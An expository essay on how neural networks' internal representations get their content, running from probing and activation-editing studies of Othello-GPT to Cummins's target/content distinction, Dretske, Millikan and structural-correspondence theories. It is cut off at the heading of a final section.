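# What Makes a Neural Network's Internal Representation About Something

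## Networks, probes and the claim that a network has a world model

A representation is something that stands for something else, as a street map stands for a town or a thermometer reading for a temperature. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes one thing stand for another, and the disagreement now matters in machine learning. Researchers report that neural networks represent things their input never showed directly. For example, they say that a network trained on lists of game moves represents the board, and that a language model trained on text represents the layout of the globe. Researchers usually call such an internal structure a world model. Definitions differ, but most require that the structure mirror the entities and relations of some domain and that the network use it.

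### Sequence models and activations

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the desired output, measures the gap with a score called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this on millions or billions of examples.

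A sequence model is a network that learns in this way to predict the next item in a sequence. It takes the items so far and outputs a probability for each item that could follow. In a language model the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a model that might assign the highest probability to "be" after "To be or not to". The dominant design is the transformer. It turns each item into a list of numbers, and a mechanism called attention updates that list, layer by layer, with information from other items in the sequence.

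A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers usually picture them geometrically. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and 512 numbers fix a point in a space of 512 dimensions, so a layer's activations for a given input are a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A property of the input may then correspond to a direction in that space, so that the further a point lies along the direction, the more strongly the activations indicate the property. The idea that networks in general encode properties as directions is still a hypothesis, though a fruitful one.

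Developers train chatbots in two stages. The first, pretraining, is next-token prediction on a very large body of text and code. It produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. The second, fine-tuning, is further training on selected material, such as example conversations, and often on human rankings of the model's answers. Some philosophers think fine-tuning can give a network's internal states a function that pretraining cannot. The running example here is a network trained only to predict the next item.

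### Probes and interventions

Good predictions alone do not show that a network contains a model of anything, so researchers examine the network's internals. A program could predict the states of a tic-tac-toe board perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) remark in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that it would not help to say such a program has a model of the game.

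The standard tool is the probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. The experimenter runs a trained network on many inputs for which the property's value is known, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe on them. The original network's weights stay fixed. If the probe then does well on inputs held back from its training, the activations carry information about the property.

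A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. It can succeed only if the activations encode the property in a fairly simple form. A non-linear probe has at least one extra layer, which lets it combine activations in more complicated ways. This makes its successes harder to interpret, because the probe may be computing the property itself rather than finding it already encoded in the activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews ways researchers have tried to guard against this. Hewitt and Liang, for instance, gave probes a control task with randomly assigned labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising. Non-linear probes tended to do well on the control task too, so their high scores on the real property were weaker evidence that the activations encoded it. Another check is to train the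 same probe on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry some information about its input, so the probe's score shows how much of a result doesn't depend on what the original network learned.

Even a well-controlled probe establishes only a correlation. Belinkov describes an experiment in which every training example had the same value for some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the task, yet a probe could still recover it from the network's activations. Li and colleagues add that the property may already be present in the input in an equally simple form, in which case the network did nothing to produce it, or that the information may be in a part of the activations that later layers never use.

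An intervention addresses the last of these worries. The experimenter changes the activations partway through a computation, runs the remaining layers, and observes the effect on the output. If a change that switches the probe's output from "singular" to "plural" also switches a language model's next word from "is" to "are", the model was probably using the information the probe detected.

### The Othello experiments

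The best-known use of both techniques involves the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight or diagonal row between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and all the enclosed discs change colour. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

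In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello games, not to win them. It had eight layers and 512 activations per item, and its vocabulary had 60 items, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The network trained only on lists of moves. Its input didn't include the board, the disc colours or the rules, or indicate that C4 is next to B4. One version trained on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. Another trained on human championship games, using four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 and keeping the rest for testing.

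The list of moves records where players placed each disc, but not the discs' current colours, which the legality of a move depends on. A disc may have changed colour several times since a player placed it. One natural way to predict legal moves is therefore to work out the current state of the board first.

The network learned to predict legal moves. Before training, its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time. This fell to 0.01% after training on the synthetic games and 5.17% after training on the championship games. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible openings, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate in this test was 0.02%. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some test positions could still have appeared in training, but the move sequences,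 which were the network's only input, were new.

Probes were then trained to classify every square as black, white or empty. On the network trained on synthetic games, the error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, against about 27% at best on a network with random weights, so training had made little difference to what a linear probe could find. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer did much better. On activations from the seventh layer they misclassified only 1.7% of squares, while the same kind of probe on random weights misclassified 26.2%. For the championship network the best figure was 9.4%. The comparison with random weights is the most important evidence here, because a probe powerful enough to compute the board from any scrambled record of the moves should have succeeded on the untrained network as well.

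Then Li and colleagues edited the activations. In each test they took an unfinished game, chose a single square and altered the activations until the probe's reading for that square changed, for example from white to black. They did this with gradient descent, the procedure that normally adjusts a network's weights, except that here the weights stayed put and the activations moved:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

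Here x is the list of activations, α sets the size of the step, and L measures the gap between the probe's output and the board the researchers wanted. Editing a single layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also use information that the edit did not change. In one case shown in the paper, the layer right after the edit restored the original colour. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth upwards.

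Each edit was scored by counting the legal moves on the altered board, taking that many of the network's most probable moves, and adding up the wrong inclusions and the omissions. Over 1,000 ordinary positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, while its unedited predictions, scored against the same altered boards, averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, using positions that no sequence of legal moves can produce, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more striking because the network could not have stored replies to positions that never occur in a game, yet its predictions followed the rules for them.

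### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's encoding of the board was inherently non-linear. Within a year, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear encoding in the same trained network. They changed only the labels, training linear probes to classify each square as mine, yours or empty instead of black, white or empty. "Mine" means the colour of the current player. With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer. With the old labels, linear probes reached 75% in their measurements, somewhat below what Li and colleagues had reported, and the non-linear probe reached 98.7%.

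The old labels failed because the players alternate, so a direction in activation space that marks "mine" goes with black discs on one turn and white discs on the next. A linear probe for black would have to read that direction one way on odd moves and the opposite way on even moves, which a non-linear probe can do but a single weighted sum cannot. The 75% is roughly the score one would expect from a probe that tells filled squares from empty ones and then guesses the colour, since about half the squares are filled on average over a game. The relative coding also suits the task, because the rules of Othello are the same for both sides. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attended only to every other move, which fits a computation in terms of "mine" and "yours".

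The linear encoding made edits much simpler. Adding the "mine" direction for a square, suitably scaled, to the activations at each layer was enough to turn its disc from "yours" to "mine". This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 with no edit and 0.12 with the older gradient method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the legal moves could often be read at an earlier layer than the board. This would not be expected if the network always worked out the board first and then derived the moves from it. The network still used its encoding of the board in late positions, since editing the encoding changed the predictions (0.112 errors, against 1.988 without an edit). Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several mechanisms side by side, some of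 which need no complete board. Some later studies of the same network have developed this suggestion, while others have looked for the board in other models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports it in seven language models trained on the game.

Nanda and colleagues also warn that the linear encoding would have gone unnoticed if nobody had thought of labels other than black and white. Those categories seemed obvious to the people who designed the first probes, but the network had organised the board differently.

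### Vehicle, content and the possibility of error

Both papers describe what they found as a representation of the board. The word "representation" covers both a vehicle and its content, and separating the two helps show what this claim adds to the measurements. The vehicle is the state that does the representing, such as the ink on a paper map or a pattern of activations in Othello-GPT. The content is the condition something must meet for the representation to fit it. For example, a map with a bridge drawn across a river fits the town only if there is a bridge there.

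Probes and edits are very good at finding vehicles but much less good at determining their content, as the change of labels shows. The same activations might have the content "there is a black disc on D3" or "the current player has a disc on D3". The second is the better guess, since the pattern goes with black on some turns and with white on others. But the moves so far determine the position, and the position determines which moves are legal, so a pattern that carries information about the board also carries information about the list of moves and about what may come next. Correlation alone therefore does not establish that the pattern represents the board rather than one of these.

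Millière and Buckner describe two conditions on which naturalistic theories of content have converged. An internal state must reliably carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information in its further processing. High probe accuracy is evidence for the first condition, and a successful intervention is evidence for the second. Experiments on Othello-GPT provide good evidence for both.

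Millière and Buckner think the two tests, even together, leave out something essential, the possibility of being wrong. In their example, flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, but bees occasionally cause it too. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees, and responding to a bee is not a mistake. Since no cause could make the state wrong, it would be an effect of the world without representing the world as being one way rather than another. The notion of information can also rule out error. Smoke carries information about fire, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, as the philosopher Fred Dretske uses the term, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Information in this sense cannot be false, so something else has to explain how a representation can be false.

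Researchers disagree about whether an experimenter must check that a state can misrepresent before calling it a representation. Harding, in a 2023 paper on representation in language processing, made the capacity to misrepresent one of three criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion, on the ground that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. Dropping it is compatible with the view that a representation must be able to be wrong, since a state can have that capacity even if no one has ever observed an error.

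Identifying a mistake in a network's representation requires a standard of correctness. Suppose that Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move, that the probe reads one square as "mine" when the moves so far make it "yours", and that editing the network's internal state to correct only that reading also corrects the prediction. Millière and Buckner, who describe a similar test for grammatical number, would count this as defeasible evidence of misrepresentation. But the test assumes that the internal state ought to match the position in the game, and it doesn't justify that assumption.

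When an experimenter edits the activations to switch a disc from white to black, the network predicts moves that fit the altered board, some of which are illegal in the game it received as input. Li and colleagues, and later Nanda and colleagues, score these predictions as correct, which is right for their purpose of testing whether the encoding drives the output. But if the activations are supposed to represent the position that the listed moves produced, the edit has made them misrepresent it, and the illegal moves result from that mistake. If they are not supposed to represent anything in particular, the edit has changed the output without causing a mistake. Probe accuracy and error counts are the same in both cases, so they cannot settle which is true. What could make this position something the activations are supposed to match, and not only something they correlate with?

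## Target and content: Cummins's distinction

A representation's target is the thing it ought to match on a particular occasion. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, who used it in *Representations, Targets and Attitudes* (1996) to distinguish what a representation depicts from what a system is using it to represent. A street map of Lyon depicts Lyon whether or not anyone consults it. If a tourist mistakenly uses it to find her way around Marseille, its target is Marseille and she will get lost, even though it is still an accurate map of Lyon.

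Cummins reached the distinction by starting with error. Philosophers usually begin with a theory of what makes a state represent something, then check whether the theory allows for mistakes. A theory on which a state represents whatever causes it leaves no room for mistakes, as the examples of the frog and the bee showed. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Cummins thought the known solutions were too contrived to convince anyone. He proposed to work out first what misrepresentation is, and then ask what a theory of representation must look like to allow for it. He admitted that this might only move the problem elsewhere.

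### The chess machine

Cummins's main example is a chess program near the end of a game. It has a king, a bishop and a knight against a lone king, which is enough to win with careful play. The program records a position as a matrix, a grid of values with one entry for each square of the board. POS(row, column) gives the piece on a square, or 0 if the square is empty. In the current position, P1, four entries differ from 0:

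POS(1,7) = k (the opponent's king)

POS(2,6) = B (the program's bishop)

POS(3,5) = KN (the program's knight)

POS(3,7) = K (the program's king)

Before the program chooses a move, a subroutine called LOOK-AHEAD explores what might follow. It predicts that the opponent's king will move into the corner (k-kr1, in the older chess notation that Cummins uses), where it is close to stalemate. A player in stalemate is not in check but has no legal move, and the game ends in a draw, so the program would lose its chance to win. To prevent this, LOOK-AHEAD considers moving the program's own king back a square (K-KB5), which gives the opponent's king somewhere to go, and predicts that it will go there (k-kr2). Cummins calls this series of three moves M and the resulting position P2.

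LOOK-AHEAD now needs a matrix of P2. The bishop and the knight have not moved, so a correct matrix would keep their entries and put the kings at POS(2,8) and POS(4,6). Instead the program builds a matrix of a different position, P3, in which the opponent is not in check but has no legal move. The subroutine therefore treats M as a line of play that ends in a draw and discards K-KB5, although that move was meant to avoid a stalemate.

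The matrix represents P3 accurately, with every piece where P3 has it. The later processing is also correct, since a program designed to win should reject a line of play that ends in stalemate. The mistake is that the program produces this matrix at a point in the computation where its design calls for a matrix of P2. In Cummins's terms, P2 is the target, and the content of the matrix is a condition that P3 satisfies and P2 does not. Producing a representation is an error when its target on that occasion does not satisfy its content.

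P2 is the target because of the matrix's role at that stage. LOOK-AHEAD requires the position after M and treats whatever matrix it gets as that position. This explains why the program built a matrix there, but not why it built a matrix of P3. To find that out, someone would have to trace the steps that filled in the entries and look for the faulty step.

An intender, in Cummins's terminology, is a mechanism whose function is to represent a certain thing. A simple visual system might be an intender for the layout of nearby objects, with smaller intenders for edges and corners inside it. In a computer program, the clearest case is a variable. Suppose a chess program has a variable named CURRENT_POSITION. The programmer wrote the rest of the program to treat any matrix in that variable as the current position, and the game determines which position is current. Cummins remarks that programmers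 name variables after their targets. The term "intender" doesn't imply that the program has conscious purposes, and Cummins leaves it to a later chapter to explain how a mechanism comes to have a representational function.

Intenders can also be nested. If M is a variable that can hold any series of moves, the intender for the position after M gets a new target each time M changes. A program with a fixed design can therefore have an unlimited number of targets, including positions its programmer never thought of.

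Because the intender sets the target, the same representation can be correct when one intender produces it and mistaken when another does. After training, Pavlov's dog produces a representation of food when it hears a bell. Cummins does not count this as an error if the mechanism that produces it has the function of representing the stimulus the dog should expect next. It would be an error if the mechanism's function were to represent the current sound.

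### The argument for independence

From the chess example Cummins draws a general conclusion about theories of representation. The argument has two premises:

1. Error is a mismatch between the target of a representation on some occasion and its content.
2. If the content fixed the target, or the target fixed the content, no mismatch could arise.

Since errors occur, neither target nor content can determine the other. A theory of content explains what it takes for a representation to be true of something. A theory of representation must also explain what it takes for a system to apply a representation to one thing rather than another. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher most closely associated with the language of thought, once told Cummins in conversation that error occurs when someone applies a representation to something it isn't true of, for example, by applying a representation of a horse to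 a cow.

A representation that names its own target can still have a different one, because the label changes the representation's content but doesn't determine how a system uses it. Cummins considers a representation with the content that the Eiffel Tower is its target. Anyone who understood the last sentence produced a representation of roughly this kind, and the mechanism that produced it had the function of representing what the sentence meant. Its target was therefore the meaning of the sentence, not the Eiffel Tower.

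Targets also differ from referents, the things that representations refer to. Someone looking in a mirror may represent her right hand when her visual system was supposed to represent her left. The referent is her right hand, the target is her left, and the error is the mismatch between them. If the target were always the referent, a representation could never refer to the wrong thing.

The argument is valid, but it does not show that content is fully independent of targets. Premise 2 is plainly true of a single occasion, because if the use of a matrix today settled what the matrix depicts, today's use could not be mistaken. But on another possible theory, a type of matrix depicts whatever such matrices were used for when the program worked properly. Content would then depend on the targets of those successful occasions, but a matrix could still miss its target today, so the possibility of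 error does not rule out a theory of this kind.

Cummins needs further arguments against such theories, and he gives some in the book's next chapter, *More about Error*. There he distinguishes a representation's accuracy, which is how well it fits its target, from its effectiveness, which is how well the system does by using it. A field mouse wastes some time and energy if it takes a crow for a hawk, but it may die if it takes a hawk for a crow. Crows greatly outnumber hawks and the mouse has to decide quickly, so a fast recognition system that raises many false alarms but never misses a hawk may be better for the mouse than a slower system that makes fewer mistakes. If "accurate" simply meant "effective", it would be hard even to state that pursuing accuracy can do more harm than good. This is an argument against any theory that defines correct representation as whatever brings success.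 It is weaker against a theory that uses past success only to fix the content of a type, and then judges each new use by whether the target fits that content.

If targets and contents are independent, so that nothing about a target constrains the content of the representations a system applies to it, the system could be wrong about that target every time. *More about Error* describes one way this could happen. A representational scheme may contain nothing that fits a given target, just as a map-maker with only three colours cannot always give neighbouring territories different ones. A system that has to use the scheme anyway makes what Cummins calls a forced error. By contrast, a zoologist who mistakes a vole for a mouse makes an unforced error, because she can represent voles but picked the wrong representation.

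Philosophers disagree about how much constant error a theory of representation should permit. Tracking theories explain representation by the way internal states track things in the world. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, argues that these theories cannot accommodate certain "clean" cases, in which a system always gets things wrong in the same way, and that this counts against them. Marc Artiga, defending theories that base content on functions, agrees that they exclude the clean cases but denies that this is a defect. For Artiga, a theory can allow for error without letting content and target differ as much as Cummins's principle permits.

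### True answers that are errors

The chess matrix can misrepresent a position even though it is neither true nor false. This is a problem for the view that misrepresentation is just false representation, and that a theory of truth would therefore also serve as a theory of error. The matrix depicts a position, and a position can fit it or fail to fit it. But the program's mistake doesn't depend on whether any real position fits the matrix. If a game in another room happened to have reached P3, the mistake would be just as bad.

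Cummins also gives a case with sentences, which do have truth values. Psychologists have found that people recognise letters more easily in a word than alone, which they call the word-superiority effect. The same holds for letters in pronounceable non-words, and Cummins calls these and words together "superwords". Suppose a student is taught that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and also that they recognise them more easily in superwords than alone, but she remembers only the first statement. A multiple-choice exam offers both statements and asks which best describes the word-superiority effect. She picks the one about words and loses the mark.

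Her answer is true, but it is an error because the question called for a different truth about letters. Cummins traces the mistake to when she stored the statement. She needed an expression for the class of superwords but stored one for the class of words. To recognize the mistake, one has to know both which things the expression "words" applies to and which class it was supposed to pick out.

Cummins uses "correctness" for the opposite of error in his sense, because English has no word for it. A falsehood can be correct in this way. To prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, a mathematician can suppose that it is rational and derive a contradiction. The proof needs the false supposition at that step, and a true one in its place would be a mistake. Goals are similar, since people generally want things that are not yet the case.

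Correctness can come in degrees, unlike truth on most accounts. A matrix with one piece on the wrong square represents P2 more accurately than a matrix with every piece in the wrong place. How much an error matters doesn't depend only on its size. One misplaced piece may turn a winning position into a stalemate, while large errors in other parts of a computation may do no harm. *More about Error* gives the example of representing mass as weight, which can introduce big errors but makes no difference when the task is only to find the heavier of two nearby objects.

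Cummins concedes that error and falsehood are still closely connected. When a program uses a matrix of P3 for the position after M, its use of the matrix amounts to the false claim that the position after M is P3. Every error of representation corresponds to a false claim of this sort. So the view that error is falsehood is wrong only in that it places the falsehood in the representation itself rather than in its use.

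### Beliefs that no data structure expresses

Cummins calls the use of a representation for a target an application. The content of an application depends on both of its ingredients:

content of application = f(represented content, target)

Under the function f, the content of an application is always that the target fits the representation. If the intender for the position after M produces the matrix of P3, the content is that the position after M is P3. If the intender for the current position produces the same matrix, the content is that the current position is P3.

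Philosophers distinguish a type, such as the letter "e", from its tokens, the individual e's on this page. Representational content belongs to types, so any matrix with these entries depicts P3, regardless of which routine builds it or why. Targets belong only to tokens, because a target depends on what a particular matrix is for on a particular occasion. The type's function might be to represent P3, but the function of producing a token of it in LOOK-AHEAD is to represent the position after M, whatever that position turns out to be.

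Cummins can therefore say that the program believes that the position after M is P3, although it contains no representation of that proposition. The matrix records where four pieces stand. Nothing in it represents M or marks the position as a future one. That part of the belief depends on where the program keeps the matrix and on what the other routines do with what they find there. Cummins even supposes that the program cannot build a data structure with the content that the position after M is P3, but it can still have the belief and store it for later use.

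A well-known theory of belief, which Fodor defended, rules this out. It holds that believing something means having a representation with the same content in the right functional role, which philosophers often describe as having it in one's "belief box". Cummins replies that an application fills this role. If the program later detects that the position after M is not P3, it should withdraw its application of the matrix. Withdrawing the matrix itself would make no sense, because the program would then lose the ability to represent P3 at all.

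Two beliefs with the same content can have different targets. Suppose one mechanism has the function of representing what is in a basket, and it produces a representation of the cat. Another has the function of representing where the cat is, and it produces a representation of the basket. Each results in a belief that the cat is in the basket. But if the second mechanism produced a representation of the cat, however good, that would be an error, because the mechanism is supposed to represent a place.

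This means that a complete description of a neural network's activation pattern might still leave out the pattern's target. If Cummins is right, researchers would have to identify the target from the function of whatever produced the pattern.

### Dretske's formula

Ten years before Cummins's book, Fred Dretske had made room for error in a similar way. A state cannot indicate falsely, any more than it can carry false information in his sense, so in a 1986 paper called "Misrepresentation", which Cummins quotes, he defined a kind of meaning that depends on function, written meaning_f. By this definition, d's being G means_f that w is F when two conditions hold:

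(a) d has the function of indicating the condition of w;

(b) d performs this function partly by indicating, through being G, that w is F.

If a fuel gauge's needle sticks at E while the tank is full, it does not indicate that the tank is empty, because the tank isn't empty. But it still means_f that the tank is empty, because a needle at E has the function of indicating that. Feser (2010) explains the idea with a bacterium that has an internal state with the function of indicating where oxygen-free water lies. When a nearby bar magnet disorients the bacterium, the state still means_f that there is oxygen-free water even though there is none.

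Cummins accepts that this leaves room for error, because what a state actually indicates can differ from what it has the function of indicating. But he identifies what it has the function of indicating with its target, so he reads the formula as nearer to a definition of targets than of content. It still isn't a proper definition of targets, for two reasons. First, it covers only indication, and Cummins thinks that most representations do not have the function of indicating anything. The matrix for the position after M, for example, could hardly have the function of varying with a position that may never arise. Second, the formula describes types, such as the needle's pointing to E in general, while only tokens have targets.

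Dretske's formula can also be read in Cummins's own terms. Condition (a) identifies what the gauge is supposed to indicate, which is the condition of the tank, and condition (b) specifies what the needle's position contributes, which is that the tank is empty. Together they give a complete claim about the tank, which looks very much like the content of an application. If so, Dretske's definition does include the target, but it gives the needle's position no content apart from the gauge's job. Whether the position has any such content is an open question.

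Feser reports that Dretske himself saw a more serious problem in the indeterminacy of biological functions. Even if the bacterium's state clearly has some function, it may be unclear how to describe what the state is supposed to indicate. Cummins's distinction does not remove this problem. His targets depend on functions, so any uncertainty about the function is also uncertainty about the target.

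### Millikan's reply

Ruth Millikan built a theory of content on biological functions in her 1984 book *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, and Cummins presented his distinction partly as a correction of theories like hers. Millikan (2000) questioned whether the two accounts differ in their fundamentals in her review of his book, *Representations, targets and attitudes*. Cummins (2000) responded in the same journal issue with *Reply to Millikan*.

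In Millikan's theory, a mechanism produces an internal item so that another part of the system, its consumer, can use it. The consumer can do its job properly only if the item corresponds to a particular thing in a particular way, and producing an item that does so is the mechanism's function. It may fail, in which case the item is incorrect. Much of this is Cummins's account in other words, and Millikan supplies the translation:

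| Cummins's term | Millikan's term |
|---|---|
| representation | icon |
| application of a representation to a target | intentional icon or, in some sophisticated cases, representation |
| content of an application | semantic content of an intentional icon |

Cummins classifies a matrix by its form alone and says that the form has content. Millikan classifies an intentional icon by both its form and what it is for, and says that only the combination has semantic content. She concludes that, on this point, they disagree about the word "representation" and not about the analysis.

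If the translation is right, the independence argument gives no reason to prefer Cummins's theory to Millikan's. Her theory also distinguishes what an item actually corresponds to from what it ought to correspond to, which is all the argument requires. An opponent of Cummins could go further and say that only the content of an application really counts as content. Error would then be ordinary falsehood, and the target would help determine the content that is false.

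Giving content to the bare form lets Cummins describe reuse. Millikan suggests that this was one of his motives, and that he thought of a representation as something one could move to another part of the system without changing what it represents. This suits the chess program well. The same matrix can serve for the current position, the position after M or a position from an old game. Something about the matrix stays the same in all these uses, and it deserves a name. The idea suits simple detectors much less well. Cummins observes that detectors for quite different things may all "light up" when they find their targets, and he accepts that any content they share must be vanishingly small. Nearly everything that a smoke alarm's signal conveys comes from what the alarm is for. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network has reusable structures like the matrix, or mostly states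 that resemble the alarm's signal.

Millikan also disagrees substantively with Cummins about attitudes. For Cummins, an application has a content before it acquires a role as a belief, a desire or a supposition, and the role does not affect its target. He had suggested in an earlier paper that belief and desire were themselves something like intenders, but in the book he withdraws this. He now says that they differ in what the system will do with a representation, not in what the representation is aimed at. Millikan objects that what the system will do with a representation and what the representation is aimed at are both matters of function. If the intended use of an item determines its target, Cummins needs to explain why the part of that use that makes it a belief or a desire does not affect the target. In her own theory, that part of its use matters a great deal, because she gives one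 principle for the content of items that state facts and a different one for the content of items that direct action.

Cummins's separation works for some pairs of attitudes. LOOK-AHEAD might treat its matrix as a firm prediction of how the game will go or as one possibility among several. In both cases, the design calls for a matrix of the position after M. The separation is harder to apply to goals. Suppose the program stores a matrix of a particular checkmate as the position to aim for, and the target is the final position of the game. The application has the content that the game ends in that checkmate. If the opponent escapes, this content is false, and by Cummins's definition the application was an error. But a player who fails to reach a goal has not misrepresented anything, and Cummins says that falsehood is normal in goals.

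Cummins could avoid this result by choosing another target, such as the position that the program's planning requires as a goal at that stage. The matrix would then be correct if it depicted that position, even if the program never reached it. But this makes the target depend on the matrix's use as a goal, which is the dependence he denies. Millikan seems to be right on this point, though her objection does not refute the distinction between target and content. It shows that a theory of targets probably has to consider whether a system uses a state to record how things are or to change them.

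A more basic disagreement concerns the content of the matrix. The chess example assumes that the matrix depicts P3 and not P2. Cummins holds that it depicts P3 because it shares P3's structure. Millikan objects that the same matrix could depict any chess position under a suitable rule of interpretation.

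## Content from shared structure

Cummins's view that a matrix depicts a position by sharing its structure is a new version of an old idea, that a representation must be like the thing it represents. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, finds this idea in the scholastic doctrine that a mind perceiving a red ball takes on the ball's redness and roundness, and in Berkeley's and Hume's view that ideas are images. A mind can't contain an actual cat, so a person thinking about cats needs something to stand in for them, and it is hard to see how a stand-in that was nothing like a cat could help her learn about cats. A salt shaker and a pepper shaker can stand for the pitcher and the batter in a baseball game, but a film of the two players would be much more useful.

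In *Truth and Meaning*, Cummins (2002) gives a similar example about milking a cow. An arbitrary mental symbol for cows can signal that the cow has been found and may call up stored knowledge about cows. But the symbol itself doesn't help you find the udder, whereas something like a picture would.

Older versions of the idea required the representation to share the object's properties, which can't work for brains or computers because a pattern of activations is not red or round. Cummins's version requires only that the representation and the object share a pattern of relations, and mathematics has exact definitions for this.

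### Isomorphism and homomorphism

A structure, in the mathematical sense, is a set of objects together with one or more relations among them. For example, four stations on a railway line, A, B, C and D from west to east, form a structure with the relation "west of". A small network that tracks a train might have four internal states, s1, s2, s3 and s4, in which a certain unit has activation 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively. These states form a structure with the relation "has lower activation than".

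An isomorphism is a mapping f that pairs each object in one structure with exactly one object in the other, leaves no object out, and preserves the relations in both directions. For all objects x and y in the first structure:

x R y if and only if f(x) S f(y)

Here R is "has lower activation than" and S is "west of". The mapping that sends s1 to A, s2 to B, s3 to C and s4 to D is an isomorphism. For example, s2 has lower activation than s4, and B is west of D. It is the only one of the 24 possible pairings of states with stations that matches R to S. Other relations may allow more than one isomorphism. If R were "differs in activation by 1" and S were "next to", the reverse pairing, from s1 at D to s4 at A, would work too.

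A homomorphism is less demanding. It may send several objects to the same one, and it has to preserve the relations in only one direction:

if x R y, then f(x) S f(y)

Suppose the second structure has only two elements, the western and eastern halves of the line, with the relation "the same as or west of", and let R be "has activation no higher than". A mapping that sends s1 and s2 to the western half and s3 and s4 to the eastern half is a homomorphism but not an isomorphism, because it loses the difference between s1 and s2. A homomorphism from a town to a map can lose detail in the same way, for instance by mapping a row of houses to one block.

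Philosophers often speak more loosely of a structural correspondence, meaning any mapping that preserves a pattern of relations. The relations on the two sides can be quite different in kind, as Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* In the railway example, one relation concerns activation and the other space.

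### Why Cummins leaves use out

Millikan's *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes* reports Cummins's thesis that representation requires only shared structure. A representation equally represents everything isomorphic to it. On this view, the network's four states represent the four stations, but also the four movements of a symphony in order of performance and four sisters in order of age. Cummins can accept this because he uses the target to pick out one thing. The states are true of the stations, the movements and the sisters without being about any of them. If the network's function at some point is to represent the railway line, its states must match the line, and it doesn't matter that they also match a symphony.

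The thesis doesn't require the system to use the shared structure, or even to be able to. Cummins argues in *More about Error* and the chapter that follows it that if content depended on use, there would be no room for error. When the chess program builds a matrix of the wrong position and throws away a good move, an observer who knows only how the program uses its matrices might decide that it plays chess and has made a mistake. She might also decide that it perfectly plays a slightly different game, which Cummins calls "schess". If use determines content, the second interpretation will always be at least as good as the first. Any evidence that the program has misrepresented the position will be better evidence that the observer has misinterpreted the matrix.

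A defender of use could say that content depends on ideal use rather than actual use. Cummins replies that this is circular, because nobody can tell which uses are ideal without first knowing whether the game is chess or schess. In his 1989 book, he had treated error as relative to an interpretation, so that the program errs as a chess player but not as a schess player. He had given up this view by 1996. It allows for error only if someone assigns the contents beforehand, and then use no longer determines them.

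The schess argument is good against theories that derive content from everything a system does. It is weaker against Millikan's theory, which appeals to the system's function, since a bad chess program can still have the function of playing chess. Even if the argument refuted every theory based on use, Cummins would still have to show that structure alone can determine content.

### Newman's objection

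Unfortunately for Cummins, isomorphisms are extremely easy to come by. The mathematician Max Newman made the point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that science gives us knowledge only of the structure of the physical world. Newman's argument works on the railway example. Pair the states with the stations in some arbitrary way:

s1 → C, s2 → A, s3 → D, s4 → B

This pairing scrambles the order of activation. But now define a new relation among the states, R*, just by listing the pairs that stand in it:

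(s2, s4), (s2, s1), (s2, s3), (s4, s1), (s4, s3), (s1, s3)

One state bears R* to another exactly when the first state's station is west of the second's. The arbitrary pairing is therefore an isomorphism between the states under R* and the stations under "west of". We can construct a relation like R* for any of the 24 pairings and any relation among the stations. If every list of pairs counts as a relation, the claim that the four states share the structure of the line means only that there are four of them.

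According to Williams, if a theory appeals only to structural correspondence, everything with parts would be a representation, and its content would be radically indeterminate. Cummins's targets were supposed to remove the indeterminacy, and they do rule out the symphony and the sisters, but they don't help with R*. If any relation counts, any four states match the railway line, however they are arranged, so a network with four states could never get the order of the stations wrong. Cummins adopted the theory to allow for error, but it would then make errors about structure almost impossible.

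The obvious response is to allow only natural relations, such as "has lower activation than", and to exclude mere lists such as R*. This helps, but it isn't clear which relations in a network are natural. Its activation patterns can be compared by distance, by angle, by which units are most active, and in many other ways. Millikan notes that mathematicians avoid this difficulty because they start with given objects and relations. Cummins applies their notion of isomorphism to concrete things, and writes as though a paper map of Chicago either is or isn't isomorphic to the city. But the sheet of paper and the city each contain indefinitely many parts and relations, and there are no two structures to compare until somebody selects some of them.

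### The projection rule

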